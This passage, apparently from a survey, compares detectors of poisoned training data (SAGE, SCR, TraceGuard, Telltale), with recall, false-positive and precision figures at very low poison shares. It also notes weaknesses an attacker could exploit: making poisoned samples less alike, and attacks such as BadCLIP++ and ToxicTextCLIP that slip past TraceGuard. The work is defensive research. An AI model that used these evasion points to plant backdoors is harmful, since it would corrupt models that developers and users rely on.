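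Finding the poisoned examples may be harder. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, a reviewer who checks at random needs to look at about 200 to find two poisoned ones. At 0.02%, the reviewer needs to check about 10,000, and people miss most poison of the kind that SAGE targets. The two examples also have to represent the rest of the poison. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisoned samples less alike, though this would make them somewhat less effective. They did not test this or what happens when one of the verified "clean" images is poisoned, and they did not build an encoder for text.

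### Patterns that poisoned samples share

A developer with no known poison can still use the fact that poisoned samples have to work together. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, look for a direction that many samples in one class share. Their method needs 30 verified clean images per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and use one of its inner layers to turn each image into features.
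2. Rebuild each image's features as closely as possible from a weighted average of clean images in the same class, and keep the remainder, r.
3. In each class, fit a mixture of two groups of remainders, one centred on zero and one shifted by a vector u.
4. Examine only classes whose shift is far larger than usual, and score each image there by how far r extends in the direction of u.
5. Flag images that score higher than the clean references would suggest.

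Yang and colleagues tested the method on twelve backdoor attacks that poisoned 0.1% to 5% of the data. Average recall was above 99.7% on all three datasets, and the average false-positive rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. The method flagged nothing in clean data. When they scored images by the size of r instead of its direction, recall fell to 70%, 16% and 25%, the same weakness that one-class detectors have.

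The low false-positive rates depend partly on the number of classes. Without step 4's selection of classes, the rates were between 47% and 63%. If only the attacked class passes the selection, false alarms can affect at most 1 in 200 images on Tiny ImageNet, even if the method flags every image in that class. The reported averages would then mean that the method removed about a fifth of the attacked class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and over 40% on the other two datasets. After retraining, accuracy on that class was 2 to 4 points lower than if Yang and colleagues had removed all the poison and no clean images.

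The selection also can't work when the main model has only two classes. It selects a class only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median deviation. With two classes, both shifts are equally far from the median, so the larger one exceeds it by exactly one median deviation. SCR would therefore flag nothing in the running example if the main model only separates complaints from everything else.

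*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) needs neither verified samples nor a trained main model, but it only works on images paired with text. It is based on the idea that a small set of poisoned samples can change a model only if they repeat a pattern and push the model in the same direction. It uses public encoders to measure six possible signs of this, such as recurring phrases and images whose neighbours have very different captions. It then ranks the data in five ways, looks for samples near the top of several rankings, and sets the number to remove according to how clearly they stand out.

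Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. For each attack, Li and colleagues poisoned the same share of samples as the original attack paper. For three of the attacks, the removal figures imply shares of about 0.3%, 0.6% and 5%.

TraceGuard did less well in further tests. It removed all the poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, when about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. But when Li and colleagues drew new samples to vary the share of poison, it found none of that attack's poison at any of the four shares they tried below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. It also removed 5% to 20% of the data from datasets that contained no poison. When another attack used two phrasings instead of one, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack was no weaker.

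High recall did not always stop an attack, either. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a follow-up test, removing all the poison cut the success rate to under 2%.

### Sensitivity to the poisoned share

Detectors that learn from the suspect data can get worse as poison gets rarer, because there is less of a pattern to find. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares seven earlier detectors and reports that all but one are sensitive to the share of data that is poisoned. Two of them, including spectral signatures, need that share as an input to set how many samples to remove.

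The Telltale method needs no verified samples. It trains a model on the suspect data and records each sample's loss after every pass. The losses of poisoned and clean samples overlap, but they fluctuate differently once training has settled, so Telltale keeps only the losses from later passes. It compresses each sample's series of losses with a small neural network, then applies a Fourier transform, which describes the series by the strength and timing of its cycles. A clustering method that needs no preset number of clusters then separates the poisoned samples. Without the Fourier transform, the false-positive rate rose to 40%.

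Gao and colleagues lowered the share of CIFAR-10 images carrying a simple backdoor from 5% to 0.5%. Recall fell only from 99.5% to 98.3%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.17% to 0.22%. They also tested Narcissus, an attack that works with a poison share of 0.05%, or 25 images. Telltale found 96% of the poison, with a false-positive rate of 0.61%, while a rival method, confusion training, found 12%. Of the shares in these tests, 0.05% is the closest to the running example's 0.02%, but with only 25 poisoned images, the 95% confidence interval for Telltale's recall runs from about 80% to nearly 100%.

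The false-positive rate on clean data was higher still, at 1.24%. A dataset with 0.02% poison is almost clean, so its false-positive rate may be closer to this figure than to the rates measured with 0.5% poison or more. Telltale also worked on two text datasets, with recall of 95% and 99%, but 1% and 3% of those texts were poisoned, far more than 0.02%.

### Precision at the running example's share

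The table applies the precision formula to each detector's reported rates, assuming those rates would stay the same if only 0.02% of the samples were poisoned.

| Method and test | Verified samples needed | Poisoned share in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, fine-tuning responses | None | 2% | 38.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| SAGE, CIFAR-10 | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | 1% | 96–100% | 0.55–1.0% | 1.9–3.5% |
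| SAGE, Tiny ImageNet | Clean and poisoned | 0.25% | 50.4% | 0.06% | 14% |
| SCR, CIFAR-10 | 300 clean | 1–5% | 99.7% | 1.96% | 1.0% |
| SCR, CIFAR-100 | 3,000 clean | 0.1–5% | 99.9% | 0.43% | 4.4% |
| SCR, Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 clean | 0.2–5% | 99.8% | 0.23% | 8.0% |
| TraceGuard, 19 attacks | None | About 0.3–5% where known | 98.4% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Telltale, simple backdoor | None | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.22% | 8.2% |
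| Telltale, Narcissus | None | 0.05% | 96% | 0.61% | 3.1% |

Precision was highest in the test where SAGE missed half the poison, because it raised so few false alarms. Some results were also much better than the averages. For example, TraceGuard removed no clean samples in three of its 19 tests.

These precision figures are probably too high, because SCR, TraceGuard and Telltale derive their scores from the suspect data. If the poison is too rare to leave a clear pattern or implant a backdoor, recall could collapse, as TraceGuard's did against BadCLIP++.

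The 2% poisoned share in the fine-tuning test is within the range of the other tests, so the kind of poison is a more likely reason the filters did so much worse there. Most of the other attacks plant a trigger or tie a group of samples to one wrong answer, while Furukawa and Oprea planted sensible questions without tying them to a wrong answer. Their filters also scored texts without looking for a shared effect on the model. None of these studies tested SCR, TraceGuard or Telltale on such data, and SCR would need classes, which a set of questions and answers doesn't have.

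Even a precision of 3% can make it much easier to find the first poisoned samples. If Telltale performed in the running example as it did against Narcissus, it would flag 192 poisoned samples and about 6,100 clean ones. A reviewer reading the flagged samples in random order would need to read about 66 to find two poisoned ones, compared with 10,000 from the full dataset. If Telltale instead had the false-positive rate measured on clean data, the reviewer would need to read about 130. With a suitable text encoder, the developer could then score every sample in the dataset by its similarity to those two. But both would be poison of a kind that Telltale can detect, so this second search could easily miss other kinds.
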